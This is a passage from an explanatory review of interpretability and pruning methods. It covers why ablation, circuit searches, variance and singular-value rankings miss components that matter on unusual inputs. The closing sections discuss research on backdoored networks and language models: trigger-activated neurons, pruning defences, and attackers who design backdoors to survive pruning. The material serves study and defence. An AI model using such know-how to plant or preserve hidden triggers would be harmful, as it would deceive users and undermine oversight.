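| ADDER gate | 1 and 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cancelling pair | 1 and −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether a head seems to matter depends on the experiment:

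| Experiment | AND gate | OR gate | ADDER gate | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one head, keep the other | Change | No change | Change | Change |
| Remove both heads | Change | Change | Change | No change |
| Start with both removed, restore one | No change | Change | Change | Change |

Ranking components by ablating them one at a time fails on the OR gate. Both heads score zero, so pruning the lowest-ranked components removes both and breaks the gate. Ranking again after each removal would prevent this, because once one head is gone, the other's score rises to 1.

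The standard circuit check ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so it misses a pair of components whose effects cancel. Restoring heads one at a time misses heads that form an AND gate, because they produce the whole output only when all of them are restored together.

Removing the heads separately and then together would reveal all four kinds of pair. But a real model has too many combinations to test. A thousand components form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three.

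### Gates in GPT-2

Methods that search for circuits by removing connections tend to lose part of each OR gate. A greedy search goes through the connections one by one and discards each one whose removal does little harm. It discards one side of the gate, then keeps the other because removing both would do more harm. Which side it keeps depends on the order of the search. Methods that train a mask for each connection also keep only one side, which depends on the masks' starting values. Methods that estimate effects from gradients can miss both sides, because they score each connection while the other is still present.

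Bushnaq and colleagues mention a related problem with gradients. If an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change in its input has almost no effect, so the gradient underestimates the effect of a full ablation.

Dropping one side of an OR gate doesn't lower a circuit's faithfulness, as with the two identical sub-circuits earlier. The smallest circuit with perfect faithfulness therefore contains only one connection from each OR gate, so searching for that circuit will leave out working parts of the model.

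Chen, Yang and colleagues try to recover these parts by running each search in both directions. One direction removes signals from a normal run, and the other restores normal signals in a run on an altered prompt. They label a connection AND if only the removal search finds it, OR if only the restoration search finds it, and ADDER if both do.

They checked the labels on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by removing either one or two connections into the same component. The results matched what the labels predict. For AND connections, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect. For ADDER connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

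However, the labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the removal search returns a much larger circuit, it will contain some ADDER connections that the restoration search left out, and these will be mislabelled as AND. The researchers therefore compare circuits of equal size, which reduces mislabelling but doesn't rule it out. The scheme also has no label for a cancelling pair, whose connections would be labelled ADDER because both searches would find them.

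The OR gates nearly always joined heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled with the same function. For instance, several induction heads, which help continue repeated patterns, fed the same later head. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a head that detects repeated tokens and a head that tracks the previous token.

Including both sides of the OR gates made the circuits more complete. Deleting a circuit found by the two-way search damaged GPT-2 more than deleting one found by removal alone, at every size from 100 to 5,000 connections. Repeated two-way searches also agreed more with each other. With trained masks and 5,000 connections, two circuits for the indirect-object task differed by about 510 fewer connections on average than with removal alone. OR gates may therefore partly explain why repeated searches return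 different circuits.

But the circuits from the two-way search were about as faithful as the others. The researchers concede that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better. The similarity also means that we can learn little from a faithfulness score about whether a circuit has left out a backup.

Knowing the gates could still help someone prune a model. If one task needs a connection and another works better without it, the researchers suggest checking whether the connection belongs to an OR gate in the first task. If it does, deleting it may work for both tasks. The researchers leave testing this to future work.

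### Backups that respond to damage

Both sides of an OR gate are active all the time, but in self-repair, components change what they do when another is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when a language model recalls facts, knocking out one attention layer causes another to increase its effect. Wang and colleagues had already found that when they ablated the heads in GPT-2 small that normally supply the name, "backup" heads took over.

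Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5 because other components make up the remaining 1.5. The head would score 0.5 in a ranking based on ablation and 2 in one based on direct effects.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) makes this comparison for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens from the model's training text. To avoid measuring noise, the researchers also averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, so ablating one of these heads would usually reveal only part of its effect.

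*The Hydra Effect* asks whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that produces the effect in the intact model or with the components that compensate when that layer is removed. The answer depends on the purpose. An explanation of the intact model should include the original layer, even if ablating it changes little. An engineer who deletes that layer needs to know about its backups, which may contribute almost nothing until it is gone. If the layer and its backups all rank low, deleting them together could do far more damage than their individual scores suggest.

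It is unclear why models have these backups. Nobody ablates a layer during normal use, so protecting against ablation looks like a waste of parameters.

### Transcoder features that are weak alone

Earlier, single ablations of transcoder features turned out to be a poor basis for ranking because most had no measurable effect. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, attribute this to redundancy and compensation between features. They also look for features that matter more in combination, using a measure of synergy:

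$$\text{Syn}(f, g) = M(\{f, g\}) - M(\{f\}) - M(\{g\})$$

Here $M$ is the amount of the original behaviour that a set of features recovers. If two features each recover 0.1 alone but 0.5 together, their synergy is 0.3.

The formula gives +1 for the AND gate and −1 for the OR gate in the first table when $M$ is the output after restoring heads. Positive synergy therefore suggests that features need each other, and negative synergy suggests that they overlap. The ADDER gate and the cancelling pair both get zero, so this measure can't detect components that simply cancel.

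Calculating synergy for every pair would take too much computation, so the method starts with a gradient-based ranking and reconsiders only features near the cut-off. It compares each one with eight features that are safely above the cut-off, takes the median synergy, and raises the feature's score if the median is positive. It ignores negative synergy, so it doesn't lower the scores of backups.

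The researchers tested this on the indirect-object task and measured the mean KL divergence from the full model:

| Features kept per prompt | Llama-3.2-1B, gradient only | Llama-3.2-1B, with synergy | Gemma-2-2B, gradient only | Gemma-2-2B, with synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Keeping 50 features chosen by gradient and synergy worked about as well as keeping 75 chosen by gradient alone, which matters if someone has to pay for an explanation of each feature. But the 50-feature circuits were still far from matching the full model, and the advantage of adding synergy almost disappeared at 100 features. On Gemma, ranking by single ablations did as well as adding synergy at 50 features, with a divergence of 0.81, but did worse in larger circuits.

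One Llama feature that fell just below the cut-off but was kept because of its synergy score responds to tokens that start with "J". Its synergy was +0.156 with a feature for given names and −0.375 with a feature for "Jacob". The researchers think that the model uses the initial letter as further evidence that a word is a name, and that the "Jacob" feature partly duplicates the "J" feature. The scores fit this explanation but don't establish how the features interact.

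The synergy score didn't recover every feature lost to pruning. In a prompt about Arthur and Ruby, one feature is active on the "and" between their names. Circuits with 100 features include it, but circuits with 50 do not, with or without synergy. The score may also miss a feature that has strong synergy with only one partner, because it takes the median over eight.

### Can a search make its own circuit?

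A search that chooses which of thousands of components to remove may find a combination that gives the right answer by accident. Suppose five nodes add +4, +3, −2, −3 and −5 to the logit of a word. Together they lower the logit by 3, but a circuit with only the first two raises it by 7, so the circuit predicts a word that the full model counts against.

This is a concern for the pruning method that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron has few connections as a result, which should make circuits easier to read. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

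For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The search gives every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron or a single channel that carries information into or out of a layer. The switches are trained to reduce both the loss and the number of nodes left on. A node that is switched off outputs its mean value over the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

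Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are sufficient, because they can do the tasks with everything else ablated, and necessary, because ablating only the circuits severely damages the model's performance. The second result suggests that there is no complete backup elsewhere, but a circuit could pass both tests and still omit components that cancel each other. Suppose the starting value of 3 in the toy network came from its own component. On ordinary prompts, a circuit with only that component would pass both tests even though it omits B and C, because it gives the right answer alone and removing it leaves the network undecided.

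The evidence is better for one of their circuits, which determines how many brackets are needed to close a list. The circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the tokens so far, so a longer list should weaken the signal. The unpruned model did make mistakes on longer lists, so the circuit correctly predicted that model's behaviour on prompts that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

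In a replication posted by February 2026, a researcher applied the pruning method to small models trained on simple stories. Weight-sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable, but further tests suggested that many were unfaithful.

One test compared a real task with a nonsense version of it. In the real task, the model reads a name and an action and then chooses "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A pruned model with about 30 nodes did the nonsense task with a loss below 0.05, or a probability above 95% for the right answer. Reaching a similar loss on the real task took about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but the original model presumably had no mechanism for that task that the search could find.

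A circuit for the real task also left out a step from the original model, in which one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no nodes to control this attention, so the head attends to all tokens equally. The circuit still works because the search kept only nodes that carry a strong signal at names and very little elsewhere. In other circuits, some nodes changed roles. One node was active on male names in the original model but on female names after pruning, with the opposite sign.

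### Circuits that fail on same-gender prompts

The replication also included a simplified indirect-object task, with prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged". The right answer is "him", matching the first person. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed in either of two ways:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name | Right answer |
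|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, then Mia | "him" | "him" | "him" |
| Mia, then Leo | "her" | "her" | "her" |
| Leo, then Samuel | "him" | "her" | "him" |
| Mia, then Rita | "her" | "him" | "her" |

Between "him" and "her" alone, the larger of the models tested gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied mainly on the second name.

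The researcher ran the pruning 100 times, changing the starting masks and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss. Many of these circuits had nearly perfect scores on the prompts used for pruning but gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on closely related prompts, in which the people had the same gender.

Mixing both kinds of prompt would have exposed this problem, but only because someone had thought of it. Other shortcuts could also work on the mixed prompts.

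### How normalisation helps a small circuit

These models use layer normalisation to rescale the running total to a standard size before converting it into logits. This can make a small amount of evidence look large.

Suppose the running total in the full model has a size of 100, and 10 of this favours the right answer. Dividing 10 by 100 gives 0.1. If a pruned circuit keeps only 2 of that 10, but removing the other nodes shrinks the total's size from 100 to 10, dividing 2 by 10 gives 0.2. The circuit then favours the right answer twice as strongly as the full model, with only a fifth of the evidence.

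To prevent this, one can divide by the full model's size instead, which gives 0.02 in the example. When the researcher froze the scaling factors at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This supports the idea that normalisation had been helping the small circuits.

But freezing did not reliably make the circuits behave like the original model. On same-gender prompts, it helped in the larger model but made the results worse in a smaller one. The researcher tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected every run.

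There are other reasons to be cautious about the replication. It used zero ablation because this produced smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The researcher later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it would have required about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. The results concern the pruning method and don't show that training with sparse weights is a bad idea.

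The researcher also checked whether the circuits contained the nodes that did the most damage when ablated one at a time. All the circuits examined did badly on this check. But many of the missing nodes were active on nearly every input and had no obvious meaning, so they may only have kept the network's activity in its normal range. It is debatable whether an explanation should include such nodes.

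Attribution graphs may suffer less from these problems, because their pruning doesn't search directly for a low loss on the task. The researcher expected this but had not tested it.

### Random and worst-case removals

To detect cancellation, researchers can remove different combinations of supposedly unimportant parts, including fractions of them. Bushnaq and colleagues train their decomposition to withstand this. At every token, a second network gives each piece of a weight matrix a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1. They then multiply the piece by a mask

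$$m = g + (1-g)r$$

where $r$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole. One with an importance of 0.6 keeps at least 60% of its strength, and one with an importance of 0 can keep any amount. If the importance values are right, the model's output should stay the same whatever the values of $r$.

In the toy network, suppose B and C both have an importance of 0. On an ordinary prompt, the network computes $y = 3 + 6m_B - 6m_C$. Removing both leaves $y$ at 3. If the masks are random, the network gives the wrong answer one time in eight, and the mean KL divergence is 0.21. The worst choice of masks removes B and keeps C, which gives a divergence of 2.7. B and C would both need an importance of 1 to pass the test, even though removing them together is harmless.

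Random masks worked fairly well on the 67-million-parameter language model described earlier, raising its loss from 2.71 to 2.84. The original model had reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training compute, so the increase is equivalent to losing about 73% of that compute. Random masks did less harm than fully removing every piece with zero importance, because they leave half of each such piece in place on average.

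Random masks can greatly underestimate the worst case. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with random masks alone, a search could find combinations that made the output worse than random. They therefore added an adversary, which repeatedly adjusts the values of $r$ in whatever direction increases the KL divergence from the original model. During training, it carries its masks over from one batch of text to the next and improves them a little each time. For the final test, it starts afresh and takes many more steps:

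| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the output after 160 steps is much worse than a uniform guess. A test that stopped at 20 steps would have shown no sign of this.

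### How free should the adversary be?

A decomposition that has nothing to do with how the model works, like the specialist networks described earlier, can pass a weak adversary's test. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme one, with a separate made-up piece for every training input. It is only a lookup table and would not work on new inputs. Restoring some of the supposedly unimportant pieces would expose it.

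Giving an adversary complete freedom over what to remove creates the opposite problem. Models can contain more circuits than neurons, and idle circuits then add a little noise to each computation. Suppose the toy network has 400 idle circuits, each of which adds or subtracts 0.02 at random. Together they usually shift $y$ by only about 0.4 in either direction. But an adversary can remove just the 200 or so that add, which lowers $y$ by about 4, from 3 to −1, and flips the answer.

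This is not a good reason to include all 400 circuits in an explanation, since removing a random half would typically change $y$ by only about 0.3. The combination that flips the answer also depends on the input, because the same circuits would add and subtract in a different pattern on another prompt.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of $r$ for a whole batch of inputs. If the noise in the 400 circuits is independent between inputs, the adversary's best choice for a batch of 128 lowers $y$ by only about 0.3 on average, instead of 4. The adversary can still exploit a real cancelling pair, because removing B and keeping C does the same damage on every ordinary prompt.

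This restriction fits how people would use a decomposition. If an engineer removes the components a model needs for biology, the model should still behave normally on other subjects. The engineer's choice is unlikely to match the noise on any given prompt about history, and if it did, only the answer to that prompt would get worse. But if the decomposition had wrongly marked half of a cancelling pair as relevant only to biology, removing that half could damage answers on many subjects.

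However, a search restricted to a shared mask could miss a combination that does great damage on one rare kind of input, because that combination may have little effect on the batch average. Someone worried about particular inputs would need to run the search on those inputs as well, using enough of them to stop the adversary from exploiting noise.

The test can also be too strict because it tests pieces separately even when they belong to the same component. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights into simple pieces first and group them into larger components afterwards. If B and C formed one component, there would be no need to test removing B alone. It isn't clear how much this extra strictness affects their results.

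In the test that reached 25.3, the adversary had to use the same masks across 128 sequences of 512 tokens each, so noise on individual inputs is a less likely explanation. Some of the damage could still come from splitting components that belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect complete robustness but suspect that much more of it is achievable.

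## Do low-variance directions and dormant neurons matter on unusual inputs?

Ablation at least tests how the output changes when a component is removed. Some rankings instead order components by how much they vary, how strongly they amplify their input or how active they are. These quantities are easy to measure, but they don't account for how the rest of the network uses the component.

### Ranking by variance, singular value and activity

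The activity of a layer at one token is a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions in that space by how much the activity varies along them across many tokens. The first direction has the greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance of those at right angles to all the earlier ones. To simplify the layer, researchers keep the activity along the top few directions and replace the activity along the others with its average.

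This ranking depends on the inputs in the sample. If a direction varies only on prompts about baseball and the sample contains hardly any, the direction's measured variance will be close to zero.

For a weight matrix $W$, researchers can use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output along the direction $u_i$. The usual way to simplify the matrix is to delete the pieces with the smallest singular values. This requires no data, but a piece's contribution also depends on how much of the input lies along $v_i$. A piece with a singular value of 0.1 and an input of 50 contributes 5, while one with a singular value of 2 and an input of 1 contributes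 2. Researchers also apply the SVD to tables of recorded activity, where it ranks directions in much the same way as PCA.

Neurons are often ranked by mean activation, their average output over a set of inputs. Like a mean effect on loss, this average can give the same score to a neuron that is very active on a few inputs and one that is slightly active on all of them.

### Why variance is not enough

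Suppose a layer's activity has only two directions, with values $a$ and $b$ that average zero and vary independently. The rest of the network computes $y = 3 + 0.1a + 3b$. Setting $b$ to its average changes $y$ by $3b$, so the mean squared change is $3^2$ times the variance of $b$. The same calculation works for $a$:

| Direction | Variance | Share of variance | Change in $y$ per unit | Mean squared change in $y$ if removed |
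|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 100 | 99% | 0.1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1% | 3 | 9 |

PCA would keep $a$ and drop $b$, although $b$ has nine times the effect on the output by this measure. A direction's average importance depends on both its variance and how sensitive the output is to it. Ranking directions by variance alone gives the right order only if the output is about equally sensitive to all of them.

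Including sensitivity in the ranking still doesn't protect individual inputs. Suppose $b$ is instead 0 on 999 prompts and −2 on the prompt about Michael Jordan in 1994. Its variance falls to 0.004 and the mean squared change to 0.036, so $b$ now ranks below $a$ on both measures. But if $a$ is 0 on the 1994 prompt, removing $b$ raises $y$ from −3 to about 3. As in the toy network, the probability of the wrong answer, "basketball", rises from 5% to 95%.

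### Four dimensions for matching brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on new ones. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after the opening brackets they match.

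There were three main kinds of test string. Some had an arrangement of opening and closing brackets that also occurred in training, but with different bracket types. Some had new arrangements, and some had deeper nesting. The full models were perfect on familiar arrangements, almost perfect on new ones, and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

The models seemed to solve the task in two steps. The first layer computed each position's nesting depth, and an attention head in the second layer used these depths to find the matching bracket. An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can attend to, then attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. In these models, keys and queries had 32 dimensions.

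Friedman and colleagues recorded the second layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training strings and used the SVD to rank their directions. They kept only the top few directions when computing attention. With four dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, it often differed from the original, even though the original still got almost everything right. It also matched the original less closely on deeper nesting. A second simplification, which replaced each key and query with the average of a cluster of similar ones, had the same problem.

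On short strings with new arrangements, the simplified models tended to attend too early in the string, at an even number of positions from the correct bracket. Dropping the directions seems to have preserved whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lost some of the precision needed to tell one depth from another. A model with eight dimensions did better overall but still failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the full model could handle.

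The failures on new arrangements also occur on ordinary inputs. Nearly every new string from the training distribution has an arrangement that did not occur in training, because so many arrangements are possible. Friedman and colleagues tested a sample of such strings and got almost the same results as on their longer strings with new arrangements. The strings with familiar arrangements were unusual, because none had more than 30 tokens. A better sample of ordinary strings would therefore have revealed much of the problem. Only the test with deeper nesting went beyond the training distribution.

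Using deeper strings to choose the directions might help, since a direction that separates levels 11 and 12 may vary little in strings with only ten levels. But the researchers point out that a feature can account for little variance even when it appears in the sample.

### A simplification that did better than the model

Friedman and colleagues also made the second-layer head attend only to the token with the highest score. This removes the small attention weights without changing the keys and queries. The simplified model closely matched the original on familiar and new arrangements, but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting.

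The simplified model improved on the original mostly at greater depths, in cases where the original gave the right bracket the most attention but also attended to others. The small weights on those other brackets seem to have caused some of the original's mistakes. Predictions based on the simplified model would therefore overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting. The circuits that failed to reproduce GPT-2's mistakes were inaccurate in the same way, since they gave right answers where GPT-2 did not.

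### Code in unfamiliar languages

The researchers repeated the test on a more practical task, predicting the next character of computer code. They trained four-layer models on Java functions with up to three levels of nested brackets, then tested them on other Java functions, Java with deeper nesting, and JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters the original model predicted correctly.

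Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages, and the difference was statistically significant. Deeper nesting in Java had no noticeable effect. The researchers suggest that human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next, so the model relies less on exact matching.

The gap was also larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. One head mattered much more than the others for repeated names. It appeared to be an induction head, which copies earlier text. When the researchers cut its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on these names fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in other languages.

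An average over all characters would hide much of this, because simplifying the head affected most other kinds of character less. But the head's low-ranked directions were already important for repeated names in Java, and became more so in unfamiliar languages. The damage from simplifying a whole circuit may also be greater than this test showed, since the researchers changed only one head at a time.

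### Features that take up little variance

A model can compute two features equally well even when one accounts for much more of the variance in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks with 32 binary inputs to output an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). The networks learned to output both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last layer before the output.

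When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of that layer in one network, its output was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature was at chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components. A plot of the top two components shows two neat clusters that correspond to the easy feature, so someone looking at it could easily conclude that the network computes nothing else.

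The hard feature had less variance, but the output was more sensitive to it. For each feature, the researchers found the direction that separated inputs with the feature from inputs without it, and pushed the activity along that direction. With a large enough push, they could flip the network's answer about one feature on every input without affecting its answers about the other. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a much smaller push.

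Rare features also tend to account for less variance. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on features present in either 50% or 10% of the data. The networks got both kinds right, but the rare features accounted for less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. Pruning by variance is therefore more likely to remove a feature that matters on few inputs. Adding more easy features to the task also pushed the hard feature further down the variance ranking, even though the network still needed it.

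These tendencies have exceptions. Some image networks represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, even though colour was easier to learn. Certain combinations of training settings also reversed the usual bias towards easy features. Low variance is therefore not a reliable sign that a feature is difficult or rare.

The experiment with principal components also doesn't show a failure on unusual inputs. The network must report the hard feature on every input, so losing it makes about half the answers wrong, and a test of that output would reveal the problem immediately. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that unusual inputs may often require harder features, which would help explain why the simplified bracket models generalised badly. This is plausible, but they did not test it on those models.

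The same bias could affect which features researchers find in the first place. Lampinen and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders, which learn features by reconstructing a layer's activity, reduce their error more by reproducing high-variance features. Transcoders are also trained to reproduce activity, so they probably have a similar bias. If so, a low-variance feature might end up in an attribution graph's error nodes and never be ranked individually.

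### Variance and average loss in GPT-2

Dropping low-variance directions can do great damage even on ordinary text. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) reduced the number of dimensions in GPT-2's running total from layer 3 to layer 8, keeping the directions with the most variance. The last column converts the perplexities into changes in mean loss:

| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Increase in mean loss (nats) |
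|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 0 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |

Keeping about 99% of the variance raises the loss by 2.41 nats, which means the probability of a typical correct token falls by a factor of 11. A model can therefore still fail when almost all of the variance is kept. Because this loss is an average, we can't tell from it whether some inputs were affected more than others.

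Salfati gives the same explanation as the two-direction example, that importance is variance multiplied by sensitivity, but also reports that sensitivity is roughly the same in all 768 directions. If these two claims fully explained the result, the directions with the most variance would also be the most important, and keeping them should have worked much better. One possible explanation is that Salfati measured sensitivity with small changes along one direction at a time. Keeping 64 dimensions removes 704 directions together, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the individual effects. The test also used only 16 samples of text, so the perplexities are rough estimates.

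In a middle layer of Mistral 7B, a larger model, Salfati also compared the 128 directions with the most variance to the 128 that best predicted the last layer's activity. The two sets overlapped by 4%, close to the 3% or so expected on the usual measure for two random sets of 128 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Variance therefore seems to have been almost no help in finding the predictive directions.

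### When the smallest singular values matter

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2025) tested the ranking by singular value on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. They sorted each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups, then deleted one group at a time from every matrix of the same type and measured the change in perplexity.

Deleting the group of largest singular values did the most damage in every type of matrix. In the matrices that compute queries, keys and values, deleting groups of smaller singular values generally did less damage. But in the two MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more harm than deleting groups from the middle, so pruning from the smallest singular values up would remove the wrong ones first.

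The shape of the matrices may explain this. In a square matrix, many singular values are close to zero before training. The MLP matrices are not square, and their singular values all start well above zero, so a very small one may be something the model learned. Staats and colleagues found that the directions for these small values often lined up with principal components of the layer's input, which random directions would not. A large input along such a direction could still contribute substantially after being multiplied by the small singular value.

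Staats and colleagues also deleted singular values from BERT, an older language model, before or after training it further to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth before this training had little effect on the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that small singular values become important during the extra training. However, the training can repair damage from deleting them beforehand, so the comparison doesn't prove that they were unimportant at the start. The researchers also warn that pruning could erase a model's safety training, but they did not test this.

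Changing the singular values without deleting any can help one task and do almost nothing for another. Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, adjusted the MLP matrices of five Llama and Qwen models with the formula

$$\sigma_i' = G\left(\frac{\sigma_i}{G}\right)^{1+\alpha}$$

where $G$ is the geometric mean of the matrix's singular values. A negative $\alpha$ makes them more equal. At $\alpha = -0.15$, one that is a tenth of $G$ grows by 41%, while one that is ten times $G$ shrinks by 29%.

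This setting raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems from 32% to 55% when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. On science questions, the best of the nine settings improved accuracy by only half a point. On harder maths problems, the best setting improved it by only 1.6 points, and had a positive $\alpha$, which shrinks the small singular values further. Luan and colleagues chose the best settings using the same questions on which they report results, so the gains are probably somewhat too high. Still, how much small singular values matter seems to depend on the task, and deleting some of them can even improve answers, as the next section explains.

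The results for GPT-2, Pythia and BERT show that a component's rank can differ from its average importance, but they were reported only as averages over text or questions, so they don't show that removing the directions caused failures on particular inputs. The results for Llama and Qwen are a little more specific because they are separated by task, but the adjustments to those models changed large singular values along with small ones.

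### Neurons that respond only to a trigger

Backdoors are an extreme case of a component that matters on only a few inputs. A backdoor is a hidden response that someone has trained into a network, which behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tried to remove backdoors from three image and speech networks without knowing the triggers. They measured each neuron's mean activation on clean inputs, which contained no trigger, and deleted neurons from one late layer, starting with the least active. They stopped when accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by more than 4%. In a further test, they retrained the pruned network on clean data.

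| Network | Trigger | Backdoor success before pruning | After pruning | After pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A certain pair of sunglasses | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | A pattern of noise | 77% | 13% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | A sticky note | 98% | 35% | 29% |

Pruning first removed neurons that were inactive on all inputs, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that were active on the backdoor's trigger but not on clean inputs, and the backdoor stopped working. Last, it removed neurons that the network needed for its normal task. The backdoor's success rate dropped sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, while accuracy on clean inputs was still close to its original level.

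This is good news for someone trying to remove a backdoor, but it also shows that low-ranked neurons can control a network's output on particular inputs while having almost no effect on an ordinary test. Neurons in these networks never output negative numbers, so a neuron whose mean output on clean inputs is exactly zero was off on every one of them. Deleting it can't change any result on those inputs, so the largest KL divergence and the churn would both be zero. A difference could appear only on inputs from outside the test set.

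Retraining on clean data without pruning hardly affected the traffic-sign backdoor, which still worked 92% of the time. Liu and colleagues explain that neurons receive no updates if they are off on all the training inputs. Engineers who retrain a pruned model to recover its accuracy probably face a similar problem. If the training data contains no examples of an unusual input, it provides little signal for relearning the right response.

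Backdoors are planted deliberately, so these experiments do not show that ordinary training also stores rare abilities in dormant neurons. A backdoor does not have to use dormant neurons either. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who expects pruning can make the network use the same neurons for its normal task and the backdoor. In the speech network, reducing this backdoor's success to 13% lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 55%, compared with 4% when the attacker had not planned for pruning. A neuron's mean activation on clean inputs also does not show whether a trigger makes it more or less active than usual.

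### Does this hold in language models?

Later work on language models only partly supports the link between backdoors and dormant neurons. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reports a similar test that removed the neurons least active on clean text. Most triggers kept their full effect until 30% of the neurons were gone, while accuracy on clean text fell steadily. This is nearly the opposite of the result in the image networks, where the trigger stopped working before normal accuracy suffered.

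Other rankings have had limited success. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), a trigger based on sentence structure still flipped 42% of a model's sentiment judgements after ordinary retraining. Pruning with a gradient-based ranking reduced this to 32%, and two other pruning methods to 37%. The neurons or heads that carried the response were evidently not all at the bottom of these rankings.

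Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, found that early-layer MLPs mattered most for the backdoors they studied. They replaced these MLPs with much simpler matrices built from principal components of the MLPs' activity, and could use the replacements to remove, insert or change a backdoor. A backdoor therefore doesn't have to depend on low-variance directions, at least when the principal components are computed from suitable inputs.

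The results may be mixed partly because many backdoors share neurons with normal behaviour. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) gives this explanation for backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. The training examples with the trigger had correct labels, so the network learned the trigger with neurons it was already using. Deleting the quietest neurons left the backdoor largely intact. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), which studies backdoors in AI agents, also cautions that even if a neuron has little effect on ordinary predictions, a given pruning rule won't necessarily remove a backdoor from it.

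*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a small part of a language model can control its response to a trigger. Li and colleagues pruned 0.1% of the neurons in six open models, which reduced the success rate of backdoors by more than 95%. The models kept an average of 97% of their performance on normal benchmarks. But Li and colleagues found these neurons by searching for inputs that acted like triggers and seeing which neurons were involved. Their results do not show that the neurons were dormant on ordinary text, or that a ranking by mean activation would have put them near the bottom.

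## Which answers change when low-ranked weights are removed?

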